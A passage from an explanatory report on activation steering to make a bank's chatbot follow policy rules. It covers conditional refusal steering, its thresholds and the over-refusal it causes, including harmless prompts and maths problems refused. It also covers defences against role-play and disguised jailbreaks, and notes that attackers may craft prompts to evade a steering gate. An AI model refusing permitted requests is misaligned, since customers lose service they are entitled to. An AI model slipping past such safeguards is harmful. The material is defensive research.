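| Tokens steered | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
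|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt and answer | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Whole prompt | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| First four of the prompt | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Last four of the prompt | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| First two and last two of the prompt | 0.92 | 1.16 |

Steering the whole prompt worked best for getting the concept into the answer, but it made the answers so much worse in other respects that it had the lowest overall scores. Steering four tokens was enough if they came from both ends of the prompt.

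In a larger test, with 500 concepts on each Gemma model and 100 on Qwen, the best prompt-only vectors scored higher than vectors added everywhere and did much less damage to the models' arithmetic. The prompt-only vectors scored 0.80 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.91 on Gemma 2 9B and 1.10 on Qwen2.5-32B.

Prompt-only vectors have two drawbacks. They require training, since a difference-in-means vector doesn't work well if the developer restricts it to a few prompt tokens. Bao and colleagues found that the two kinds of vector work in different ways and point in different directions. The influence of prompt-only vectors may also fade in long conversations. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, they did worse than vectors added at every token on the two Gemma models, but better on the much larger Qwen. A prompt in which a customer pastes several pages of a fund's brochure would be a good test.

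### Why the strength is hard to set

Steering hardly changes the answer if the strength is too low and makes the text incoherent if it is too high. Fan and colleagues give the example of steering a model to use emojis when it explains machine learning. A weak vector produces an ordinary definition, a suitable one adds a few emojis, and a strong one makes the definition break off into a long row of emojis.

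Researchers tested each difference-in-means vector at 45 strengths. As strength increased, the share of successful answers rose and then fell. The position and width of the peak varied greatly between concepts and, to a lesser extent, between questions. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the model from no effect to broken text. The scale also depends on the method used to build the vector. On two of the three models, vectors taken from probes needed strengths about 20 times as high as difference-in-means vectors did.

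Too much strength probably breaks the text because it makes the activations of different tokens point in nearly the same direction. Each transformer block rescales an activation to a standard size before using it, so its direction matters more than its length. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 2, 0). Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.26. Adding the vector (2, 0, −1) at a strength of 0.5 raises the cosine only to 0.37, so the two tokens remain quite distinct. At a strength of 10, the activations become (21, 1, −9) and (19, 2, −10), and the cosine is 0.996. The later layers then receive almost the same input for both tokens, and most of the information about what the customer asked is lost.

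### Letting the activation set the strength

A fixed strength gives every activation the same push, including those that don't need it. Stolfo and colleagues calculate a separate strength for each activation. They first shrink or stretch *v* to a length of 1, which gives a vector *u*. The projection of an activation onto *u*, written *h·u*, measures how far the activation already lies in that direction. The strength is then

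*c* = (average projection for examples with the instruction) − *h·u*

and the steered activation is *h* + *cu*. Every activation ends up at the average position of the examples that had the instruction.

In the three-number example, *v* has a length of √5, or about 2.24. The projection onto *v* is 1.79 for the compliant average, (2, 1, 0), and 0.45 for the activation (1, 1, 1). The difference, 1.34, is *c*, and the steered activation is (2.2, 1, 0.4). If an activation's projection already equals the target, *c* is zero and the activation doesn't change. If the projection is above the target, *c* is negative and steering moves the activation back.

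Stolfo and colleagues tested this on formatting instructions in four models of up to 9 billion weights. When the prompt didn't mention the format, the models followed it about 10 percent of the time without steering and about 30 percent with it. When the prompt did state the format, steering produced a statistically significant improvement in only one of the four models. The formula therefore avoids some trial and error, but difficult rules remain difficult to enforce. For instructions to use or avoid a particular word, they started from the formula's result and searched nearby values for a better one.

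If the bank applies this formula to a refusal rule without conditional steering, even a harmless question about opening hours gets one of the strongest pushes towards refusal, because its activation is far from the average for refusals.

### Checking that the chatbot still writes well

The developer should check fluency at every strength being considered. One common measure is perplexity, which rises as the model gives lower probabilities to the tokens of a text. If it gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) recommends measuring the steered model's perplexity on good text, such as a collection of high-quality conversations, and running small versions of standard benchmarks. A sharp rise in perplexity suggests that the vector has impaired the model's general ability to produce language.

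A fluent answer to the wrong question can still have low perplexity. To detect such answers, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each request would contain, then use them to check the steered answers. The bank could use similar questions, such as "Does the answer state the fund's annual fee?"

### Predicting the result from the first few words

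Testing many strengths on many questions means generating and grading a huge number of answers, most of them bad. SteerBoost, a system built by Fan and colleagues, predicts whether an answer will work from its first six tokens. It generates these tokens with steering, then runs the same tokens through the unsteered model and compares the activations at several layers. Because the text is identical in both runs, any difference must come from the steering. A classifier made of many small decision trees uses these differences to predict whether the finished answer will be under-steered, successful or over-steered.

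With difference-in-means vectors, the classifier's macro-F1 was about 0.8 on concepts it had trained on and about 0.72 on new ones. Macro-F1 averages accuracy over the three outcomes, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier caught about nine in ten over-steered answers. Its most common error was mistaking a successful answer for an under-steered one. The first two tokens supplied more than three quarters of the useful information, so the outcome is often fairly clear before the model finishes its first sentence.

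The researchers then used the predictions to decide which strengths to try first for each question. Trying up to 20 of the most promising ones found a working strength 98 percent as often as trying all 45, and the model generated only about 11 percent as many tokens.

This would save a developer a lot of time during testing. It is less useful for a live chatbot, because the search still generates complete answers and has another model grade them until one passes. The classifier also needs a large set of graded answers to train on, and nobody has shown that it works on models with more than 3 billion parameters.

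### Is a steering vector a dial for one concept?

Two experiments in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) contradict the assumption that a steering vector's direction selects a concept and its strength sets how much of that concept appears in the answer. In the first, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. At each strength, the vector produced only the task for that strength, so increasing the strength would replace one behaviour with another.

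In the second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steered the model well on a separate task. When he added them together, the model did neither task and instead did a third, unrelated one. The interference that *ORBIT* measured between tone vectors was milder, because the angle between those vectors gave some idea of what to expect.

Hewitt deliberately searched for these vectors. His experiments prove that they exist, but a vector computed from ordinary contrast pairs might almost never behave like this. Hewitt answers this objection by arguing that an average of activations is no more natural than a trained vector, and he invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely. That seems fair as a theoretical argument, but it leaves open how often a developer would run into the problem by accident. The steady rise and fall that Fan and colleagues saw suggests that most vectors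 behave more simply.

Other evidence also suggests that a vector can work without representing its concept cleanly. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla built vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B with four methods. He broke them down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of simpler features, many of which seem to correspond to single concepts. The feature for the intended concept was among a vector's top 20 in at most 0.4 percent of cases. This could be partly because the autoencoder's features don't match the concepts as people understand them.

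Why, then, does adding a vector work as often as it does? Part of the answer is that almost any smooth function looks like a straight line over a short enough distance. Suppose *g* lists how much the log-odds of a compliant answer change when each number in the activation increases slightly. Then

log-odds with steering = log-odds without steering + *α*(*g·v*) + terms in *α*² and higher powers

At low strengths the higher-order terms are tiny, and the effect is proportional to *α*. This is the straight line that *Belief Dynamics* found over a moderate range, with *g·v* in place of its constant *k*. This linear relationship doesn't depend on the model storing compliance as a direction. *g* also changes from one activation to the next, which helps explain why the same vector works on some questions and backfires on others, as Tan and colleagues found. As *α* grows, the higher-order terms dominate,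 and they could produce a different behaviour altogether.

In practice, the straight line often extends far enough to be useful, though we can't tell from the mathematics how far. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors works well, that models learn many concepts in a form that is easy to read out, and that some directions may really be linear. He advises relying on thorough testing instead of the theory. If the bank has tested its vector at a strength of 2, it should test again before moving to 2.5. It should also test its tone and advice vectors together, even if each works well alone.

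## Applying the vector only to requests the rule covers

The bank now has a vector that makes its chatbot decline to recommend investments. It needs conditional steering so that the chatbot still answers all other requests. The main difficulty is testing whether the rule applies to a request, and a test that looks accurate can still produce more wrong refusals than right ones.

### Why the vector can't sort requests by itself

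Steering every request at the same strength can't reliably make the chatbot refuse investment questions while still answering questions about opening hours. Over a moderate range, steering raises the log-odds of a refusal by a roughly fixed amount, and the two kinds of question start with similar log-odds because general safety training gives the chatbot little tendency to refuse investment questions. Suppose the log-odds are −4 for an investment question and −5 for one about opening hours, so the chances of refusal are about 2 percent and less than 1 percent. Steering that adds 7 to the log-odds raises the first chance to 95 percent and the second to 88 percent.

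*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) tested an always-on refusal vector in seven open models of 1.8 to 32 billion parameters. With the vector on, the models refused between 46 and 99 percent of harmless prompts. In the largest model, Qwen 1.5 32B, the vector raised refusals of harmless prompts from 3.0 to 80.6 percent, but refusals of harmful ones only from 80.7 to 84.4 percent. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found the effect of a refusal vector strongest in Llama models.

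### A test on the activations

Lee and colleagues' solution, conditional activation steering or CAST, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector *v* is an ordinary steering vector, here one for refusal. The condition vector *c* represents a kind of request, such as a harmful one. The steered activation is

*h′* = *h* + *f* × *αv*

where *f* is 1 if the request passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. The test takes the projection of *h* onto *c*, which is the part of the activation that lies along *c*:

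projection = ((*c·h*) / (*c·c*)) × *c*

The software then calculates the cosine between *h* and this projection and compares it with a threshold, *θ*. For example, let *c* be (1, 1, 0) and *θ* be 0.5. If a request's activation is (1, 1, 1), the projection is (1, 1, 0) and the cosine is 0.82, so the software adds the vector. If the activation is (0, 1, 3), the projection is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the cosine is 0.22, so the software doesn't add it. In practice, Lee and colleagues also squash each number in the projection to between −1 and 1, which they found made the test more predictable.

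They built the behaviour vector by attaching typical openings of refusals and compliant replies, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me", to 100 ordinary instructions. For the condition vector, they compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless ones. They averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens and used principal component analysis to find the main direction of difference. The bank would instead compare requests for investment advice with permitted questions about the same products, because otherwise *c* might represent any mention of a fund.

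CAST runs the test only once, while the model processes the prompt. If the request passes, the software adds the behaviour vector for every token of the reply. Testing once adds little computation, but one decision then covers the whole answer. A customer who asks what the bond fund charges and whether to buy it will get either a refusal of both questions or an unsteered answer to both.

### Finding the layer and the threshold

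A search over the training prompts sets the test. The software records the similarity score for every prompt at each layer, then tries many combinations of layer, threshold and direction. The direction determines whether the vector switches on above the threshold or below it. Both are worth trying because harmful prompts can turn out to be less aligned with *c* than harmless ones. The software gives each combination a score called F1:

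F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of harmful prompts that switch the vector on, *FP* is the number of harmless prompts that switch it on, and *FN* is the number of harmful prompts that don't. A perfect test scores 1, and the software keeps the combination with the highest score.

For Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion weights, the search selected a test for similarity below 0.048 at layer 7. The behaviour vector acts from layer 15 onwards, so the test finishes before steering begins. Thresholds don't carry over between models. Useful values were between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes and between 0.4 and 0.6 for another model, Zephyr.

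### How well the test works

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they hadn't used to build the vectors. The table shows the share of prompts that three of the models refused. All three were available by 2024.

| Model | Prompts | Unsteered | Vector always on | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | Harmful | 45.8% | 100% | 90.7% |
| | Harmless | 0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
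| OLMo SFT 7B | Harmful | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% |
| | Harmless | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | Harmful | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% |
| | Harmless | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |

The condition removed almost all refusals of harmless prompts and kept most refusals of harmful ones. For comparison, an unsteered Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, refused 76.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 2.0 percent of the harmless ones.

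The test was fairly easy, though. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions, such as naming the continent that contains Tunisia, and few people would confuse them with the harmful ones. The harmful training prompts were variations on prompts from the same benchmark as the test prompts. The scoring also counted any reply containing a listed phrase, such as "harmful" or "illegal", as a refusal, so it would have included replies that warned about the law and then helped.

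CAST failed seriously in later tests on prompts further from its training data. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, applied it to three newer models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Without steering, the models solved between 79 and 96 percent of a set of grade-school maths problems. With CAST, all three scored zero on that set and on a harder one. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the condition misclassifying maths problems as malicious prompts.

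Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, traced the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B to the search's choice of layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25, which put many maths questions on the wrong side. This is probably because the threshold was chosen to separate harmful prompts from everyday instructions, so prompts that resemble neither can fall on either side of it. Both groups were comparing CAST with their own methods. A developer who saw such a result could add maths questions to the harmless examples and search again, but the bank can't anticipate everything customers will type.

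### Joining and reversing conditions

Most policies forbid more than one thing. Lee and colleagues built separate condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, and combined them with a logical OR, so the software adds the refusal vector if a request matches any of them. Each condition has its own layer and threshold. The bank could treat investment advice and tax advice as separate conditions and add or drop one without changing the other.

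However, using more tests can wrongly flag more permitted requests. If five tests each wrongly flag 2.2 percent of permitted requests, and their errors are independent, together they flag about 10.5 percent of those requests (1 − 0.978⁵).

Reversing a test turns it into an allowlist rule. A health company could have its chatbot refuse any request that fails the test for health questions. This requires only one condition vector, and it worked on topics that Lee and colleagues hadn't used to build the vector, including gambling and financial advice.

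Applying the vector conditionally works less well when the permitted topic is close to others. In one experiment, confining a model to hate speech made it refuse other topics more reliably than confining it to legal opinions did. Lee and colleagues found that results were better for topics whose prompts were further in meaning from the other topics' prompts. Questions about law overlap with questions about crime, health and money, so their activations are similar. A threshold loose enough to admit most legal questions also admits many that only resemble them.

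This is a problem for the bank because the requests it forbids are about the same products as the ones it permits. A reversed test for banking questions would block questions about recipes and homework but probably let through "Should I buy the bond fund?"

Standard tests can miss mistakes on closely related requests. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four steering methods, including CAST and AlphaSteer, on harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones.

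For each of 50 requests that a model had wrongly answered, researchers wrote five harmless prompts with the same structure and five that reused its alarming words. Methods that blocked harmful variants well could also refuse many of these harmless prompts, even when scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. The bank could write similar prompts for "Should I move my savings into the bond fund?", such as "Should I bring my passport to the branch?" and "How do I move my savings into the bond fund?"

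### When forbidden requests are rare

Lee and colleagues' test set was almost half harmful, but most of a real chatbot's customers ask permitted questions. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 requests break the rule, and that the system performs as CAST did on Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B:

| | Requests | Refusal rate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 100 | 90.7% | about 91 |
| Permitted | 9,900 | 2.2% | about 218 |

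The chatbot refuses 309 requests, and about 71 percent of those refusals are mistakes. If 10 percent of requests broke the rule, the same system would make about 907 correct refusals and 198 wrong ones, so only 18 percent of its refusals would be mistakes. The bank therefore has to estimate how often customers ask for advice before it can tell whether a test is good enough.

If 100 of every 10,000 requests are forbidden, the chatbot can wrongly refuse only about 10 of the 9,900 permitted ones, or 0.1 percent, to keep mistakes to a tenth of all refusals. A test set of 500 harmless prompts is too small to confirm such a rate. Even if the chatbot refused none of them, its true rate of wrong refusals could plausibly be as high as 0.6 percent.

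The usual search for a threshold makes this worse because it uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose a stricter threshold caught only 75 percent of forbidden requests but wrongly flagged only 0.2 percent of permitted ones. On an equal mix, its F1 would be 0.86, compared with 0.94 for the threshold in the table, so the search would reject it. If only 1 percent of requests were forbidden, the stricter threshold would score 0.77 and the one in the table 0.44. The bank should weight its examples to match real traffic and decide how many missed violations it would accept to avoid one wrong refusal.

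### Making the push depend on the request

CAST's test has two outcomes, so a request just past the threshold gets the full push. Sheng and colleagues' AlphaSteer replaces the test and the fixed vector with a matrix, *Δ*, that calculates a different push for each activation:

*h′* = *h* + *λΔh*

Here *λ* is the steering strength, and *Δ* is chosen so that *Δh* is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for malicious ones.

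The first requirement relies on a null space, the set of inputs that a matrix maps to zero. Suppose activations have three numbers, and the third is always zero for permitted requests, as in (1, 3, 0) and (2, 1, 0). A matrix that uses only the third number maps them all to zero. If the refusal vector is *r*, the matrix can output *r* multiplied by half the third number. A forbidden request with the activation (1, 1, 2) then gets all of *r*, while a borderline one at (1, 1, 0.2) gets a tenth of it.

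Real activations rarely have a component of exactly zero in any direction, so Sheng and colleagues find the directions in which activations from harmless prompts are smallest, treat those components as zero, and restrict *Δ* to those directions. Under this restriction, they fit *Δ* by least squares so that its output for malicious prompts is as close as possible to *r*.

They tested the result on seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The middle column shows results on safe questions, which test for over-refusal.

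| Steering | Jailbreaks defended | Safe questions answered | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Vector always on | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |

AlphaSteer blocked attacks nearly as well as the always-on vector and otherwise performed much like the unsteered model. It was weaker in some tests, stopping only 63 percent of attacks written in cipher on Llama 3.1 8B. It also protects permitted requests from steering only if they resemble the harmless examples. If the bank's examples include no questions about bond funds, nothing keeps *Δh* small for those questions.

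Covering the range of harmless requests takes a lot of data. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *FineSteer* that AlphaSteer learned from 12,000 general prompts. When they cut this to 2,000, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 70.4 percent of the safe questions and 55 percent of the maths problems.

Their own method, FineSteer, concentrates on the requests that need steering, which are easier to describe than everything else a customer might ask. It subtracts the average activation of these requests from each one and finds the few directions in which they vary most. For a new request, it subtracts the same average and calculates

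score = squared length within those directions / total squared length

Suppose each activation has three numbers, and the directions correspond to the first two. A request at (2, 1, 0.5) after the subtraction scores (2² + 1²) / (2² + 1² + 0.5²), or about 0.95, and gets the vector at full strength. A request at (0.5, 0.5, 3) scores about 0.05 and gets almost no steering. The developer sets the threshold from the scores of known cases and can refine it with harmless examples.

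FineSteer then builds a vector for each request. It sorts the differences between good and bad training answers into clusters, mixes the clusters' average vectors according to the request's activation, and adds a small learned correction. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering every request cut the maths score from 97 to 34 percent, and the gate restored it to 95 percent. The tailored vectors stopped 97 percent of one type of jailbreak, compared with 88 percent for a single fixed vector. With only 2,000 general prompts, the model still answered 95.5 percent of the safe questions.

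Weng and colleagues, who tested models with 3 to 9 billion weights, warn that an attacker might craft prompts to score low on the gate. A more ordinary problem for the bank is that "What does the bond fund charge?" and "Should I buy the bond fund?" may both lie mostly within the directions for investment questions, in which case the gate would steer both. The most useful examples to add would be harmless questions about the bank's own funds.

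### Testing each token instead of each request

A chatbot can also start a reply well and go wrong halfway through. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) check the activation at every token. They train a classifier to separate activations from good and bad replies, which gives a direction and a boundary along it. They leave a token's activation unchanged if its projection onto the direction is above the boundary, and otherwise correct it in one of two ways.

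Steer-to-target moves a token's projection to a fixed value typical of good replies. Steer-to-mirror reflects the projection across the boundary, so the worst tokens move furthest. If the boundary is 1 and the target is 2, a token at 0.8 moves to 2 with steer-to-target but only to 1.2 with steer-to-mirror. A token at −3 moves to 2 with steer-to-target and to 5 with steer-to-mirror.

Herbster and colleagues tested steer-to-target and steer-to-mirror on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B, much larger models than most steering studies use. System prompts told the models to be dishonest or dismissive, and the researchers used steering to restore honesty or compassion. Both methods worked about as well as adding a fixed vector to every token, but they damaged general ability less and caused less repetition in long conversations. Steer-to-mirror did the least damage. Steer-to-target impaired Llama when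 steering for honesty, because tokens from neutral prompts fell near or below the boundary and the method corrected them needlessly.

These methods suit rules about how every reply should sound, such as the bank's tone rule. They would work badly with a plain refusal vector, since almost every token of a normal, helpful answer would count as not refusing enough. A classifier that distinguished describing a product from recommending it might work better. The sentence about the fund's fee could then be left unchanged, and steering could begin when the reply started to recommend the fund. Herbster and colleagues tested only honesty and compassion, so this is a guess.

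A related method keeps activations within their normal range. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play up to 275 characters and compared the activations with those from the models' ordinary replies. The difference gave a direction, which they called the Assistant Axis, that measures how close a model is to its usual behavior. Conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature tended to move the model away from that behavior, and harmful replies were more common when it was further away.

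Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum, *τ*, for the projection onto the axis:

*h′* = *h* − *v* × min(*h·v* − *τ*, 0)

Suppose *v* has length 1 and *τ* is 2. If the projection is 3, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the projection is −1, the minimum is −3, so the software adds 3*v* and the projection becomes 2. Lu and colleagues set *τ* at the 25th percentile of their recorded projections, and capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. This cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall scores on four ability tests. Those jailbreaks had succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, so many would still get through.

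A model's normal activations differ by language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the measurements on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The model's default activation was above the English-calibrated minimum only in English. Capping would therefore change the model's default activations in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with little text online. Yoo and colleagues calculated this from average activations and didn't measure how it would affect replies. Still, a bank that serves customers in Spanish should set and test a separate minimum for Spanish.

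### Redirecting the answer instead of refusing

Wrong refusals would matter less if the chatbot still said something useful. *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeSteer, which uses a separate vector for each category of harm. Each vector points from the average activation for unsafe text in that category to the average for safe text, so it steers the model toward safe text rather than toward refusal. When asked for insults for a pale person, a steered model suggested asking "Are you okay?"

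Steering cut unsafe replies about terrorism and organised crime from 85 to 3 percent in Llama 3 8B, but only from 83 to 48 percent in Llama 2 7B. Writing quality often fell too. In the Llama 3 test, average coherence dropped from 2.5 to 2.0 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4. Ghosh and colleagues say the method isn't reliable enough to be the only safeguard. They also tested prompts whose category they already knew, so a live system would still need a condition for choosing the vector.

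Kwon and colleagues found that SafeSteer often produced stock refusals anyway when the underlying model was inclined to refuse. Their method, AltSteer, starts with a refusal and moves towards an explanation or a safe alternative. It uses a refusal vector and a second vector computed from the difference between explained and bare refusals. At token *i* of a reply of at most *T* tokens, the strengths are

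refusal strength = starting value × (1 − √(*i*/*T*))

alternative strength = starting value × (1 + √(*i*/*T*))

A quarter of the way to the limit, the refusal vector is at half its starting strength and the other vector is at one and a half times its starting strength. The bank might use this setting to get a reply like "I can't recommend a fund, but here is what each one charges."

AltSteer's gate suits the bank less well. It averages the cosine similarity between the request's activation and the refusal vector over all layers, and steering is applied if the average is above zero. Kwon and colleagues found that this separated harmful prompts from maths questions more consistently than CAST's threshold did. But the gate detects requests that the model already tends to refuse, and a general-purpose model has little tendency to refuse when a customer asks which fund to buy. The bank could keep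 the two-stage steering and replace the gate with a condition built from its own examples.

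## How steering compares with prompting, fine-tuning and filtering on compliance

The bank now has a vector, a strength and a condition, and needs to know whether they would make the chatbot follow its rules more often than a policy prompt, LoRA or a filter would. Research answers this only partly, because none of the main studies compares all four methods on following a policy. One tests steering, prompts and LoRA on workplace values, and another tests prompts, LoRA and filters on organisations' own rules. A third ranks steering against prompts and fine-tuning on a task that only resembles following a policy. In these studies, a prompt usually works better than steering alone, and steering looks most useful as an addition to a prompt.

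### A test on workplace values

Mittal and colleagues, who steer workplace assistants towards company values, ran the closest thing to a direct test. They used invented workplace situations, each labelled with the values it involves, on average about four from a list of 21 that includes confidentiality, integrity and innovation. In one, a manager is considering letting an intern build an algorithm from sensitive customer data without asking the privacy team. The model describes what it would do, and a larger model judges whether the answer complies with, violates or doesn't address each value. Only "complies" counts as a success.

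The main score is the share of 800 test situations in which the answer complies with every relevant value. Without any intervention, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 87 percent of individual values, but with all the relevant ones in only 61 percent of situations.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Policy prompt | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
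| LoRA | 63.8% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| Steering | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Steering and policy prompt | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

Steering alone added 2 to 5 points. The prompt added more on Qwen and Mistral, but slightly lowered the score of Phi, the smallest of the three at 3.8 billion weights. All three did best with steering and the prompt together. The prompt listed only the values relevant to each situation, which helped its results. A company's real prompt would have to list all 21 values, and the model would have to identify which ones applied.

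Most failures were omissions. In a check on 400 of the situations, unsteered Mistral complied with 87 percent of the values and violated about 1 percent, so it never addressed most of the rest. Compliance was lowest for innovation, at 33 to 39 percent before any intervention. For example, when an employee asks how to access customer data undetected, the prompted Mistral refuses and points to the proper channels, which fails on innovation. With steering added, it also proposes improving the workflow, and passes. The study therefore mostly measures how well a model covers everything it should, which is closer to the bank's rule about mentioning the risk of loss than to its ban on investment advice.

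### Why the vectors for different values came out alike

Mittal and colleagues began with ordinary contrast pairs. They had each model answer the training situations twice, once with instructions to uphold all the relevant values and once with instructions to disregard them. For a confidentiality vector, they averaged the differences over the situations that involve confidentiality. But the two answers in each pair also differ on the situation's other values, such as integrity and innovation, and the same pairs go into the vectors for those values. The 21 vectors were nearly identical, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94 depending on the model, and each represented something like general good conduct.

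Suppose that respecting confidentiality shifts an activation by (1, 0, 0) and showing innovation shifts it by (0, 1, 0). If one answer does both and the other does neither, their activations differ by (1, 1, 0). With that difference as the vector for both values, the developer can't strengthen one without strengthening the other.

*VIAS* (value-isolating activation steering) solves this by leaving out one value at a time. One prompt lists all the values relevant to the situation, and the other lists all but one. In the example, if the second prompt omits only innovation and the model still respects confidentiality, the answers differ by (0, 1, 0), which is the vector the developer wants.

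Models don't always answer as instructed, so the researchers kept a pair only if the judge found that the first answer complied with the chosen value and the second didn't. Both answers also had to comply with at least half of the other values. Of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model, 384 remained for Qwen, 753 for Phi and 803 for Mistral. The average absolute value of the cosines fell to about 0.1 on Qwen and Mistral and 0.45 on Phi.

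The vectors were now fairly distinct, but they still didn't control separate values. Mittal and colleagues steered towards one value at a time on another set of situations. They then divided the change in compliance with that value by the average size of the change for the other values. A ratio above 1 would mean a vector mainly affects its own value. The ratios were −0.53 on Qwen, −0.14 on Mistral and 0.45 on Phi. The negative ratios mean that steering towards a value made Qwen and Mistral comply with it less often on average.

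Picking vectors to suit each situation scored lower on all three models than applying a single averaged vector to every situation, although the two versions also weighted the vectors differently. All the steering results in the table come from the averaged vector.

Even so, the way the researchers built the pairs affected the result. Adding a vector from ordinary contrast pairs to the policy prompt barely changed the scores on Qwen and Mistral and lowered Phi's to 57.8 percent. The reason may be that in every *VIAS* pair, one answer covers the whole list of values and the other misses something. The averaged vector might then represent completeness rather than any particular value. That would fit with its working best when the prompt contains a list to complete, but Mittal and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it's right, the bank could use such a vector to make the chatbot more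 thorough about its written rules, but couldn't adjust each rule separately.

### How solid the gain over prompting is

With steering added to the prompt, Qwen went from failing to passing in 77 of 800 situations and from passing to failing in 59, a net gain of 18. The counts were 98 and 73 for Mistral, and 155 and 58 for Phi.

| | Gain over the prompt alone | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.3 points | 0.108 |
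| Mistral-7B | 3.1 points | 0.054 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 12.1 points | below 0.001 |

The *p* value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if steering had no effect. Only Phi's gain is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Phi was also unusual in that the prompt alone made it worse. Steering at layer 16 produced the gain, but steering at layer 27, where a probe had read the values most accurately, did not. The researchers don't know why Phi gained so much more than the other models.

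The comparison probably favors steering a little. The table uses the steering strengths that scored highest in the paper's sweep, and the scores are identical, so the researchers seem to have chosen the strengths using the test situations. They tried only one wording of the prompt and didn't tune it in this way. In a check on Qwen at a strength of 32 instead of 24, one version of a second judge model rated steering plus the prompt lower than the prompt alone, but the difference wasn't significant.

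This second judge was also much harsher, scoring the unsteered models 16 to 17 points lower. The same main gains were significant under both judges, so the differences between methods are more trustworthy than the percentages. Labelling was hard for people too, with two annotators agreeing on 77 percent of the 248 values they labelled.

The LoRA results come from a single training recipe. Mittal and colleagues trained each model on about 1,750 to 2,110 of its own answers that the judge had passed on every value, tried three learning rates, and chose among 27 saved versions using 200 separate situations. Compared with the original models under matched settings, LoRA raised Qwen's score by 2.0 points, lowered Mistral's by 1.9 and raised Phi's by 3.0. Only the change for Phi was clearly different from zero. The effects may be small because a model has little to learn from answers it can already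 give.

LoRA was also never tested together with the policy prompt, which would be the fair comparison for steering with the prompt. The 69.6 percent in the table therefore doesn't show that steering beats fine-tuning. LoRA did better on another measure, correcting 36 percent of the individual values on which Qwen had failed, compared with 21 to 24 percent for steering without the prompt.

### Prompts and filters against forbidden requests

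The best evidence on prohibitions comes from Choi and colleagues, who tested chatbots for eight invented organisations. Their 5,920 questions are of four kinds: plainly permitted requests, plainly forbidden requests, permitted requests that sound forbidden, and forbidden requests in disguise. In one permitted request that sounds forbidden, a user says that a colleague has collapsed clutching their chest, but asks the healthcare chatbot only for the emergency unit's phone number and entrance. Disguises include hypothetical stories, analogies and appeals to statistics. For example, a bank's customer might ask its chatbot which fund a character in a novel should buy.

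With the rules in the prompt, the models refused 13 to 40 percent of plainly forbidden requests, and 14 to 34 percent at the invented financial firm. Across all eight organisations, GPT-5 refused only 3 percent of disguised requests, and Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the seven models, refused 20 percent. Choi and colleagues presented the work in July 2026, but the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

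They then tried three remedies. The table shows the share of requests that Claude Sonnet 4 handled correctly. Every test included the policy prompt.

| Added to the prompt | Plainly permitted | Tricky but permitted | Plainly forbidden | Disguised forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% | 92.8% | 22.1% | 20.5% |
| An order to refuse at once | 99.0% | 92.3% | 23.1% | 19.8% |
| Eight worked examples | 98.1% | 87.2% | 28.0% | 33.9% |
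| A filter on requests | 93.3% | 36.9% | 96.5% | 60.6% |

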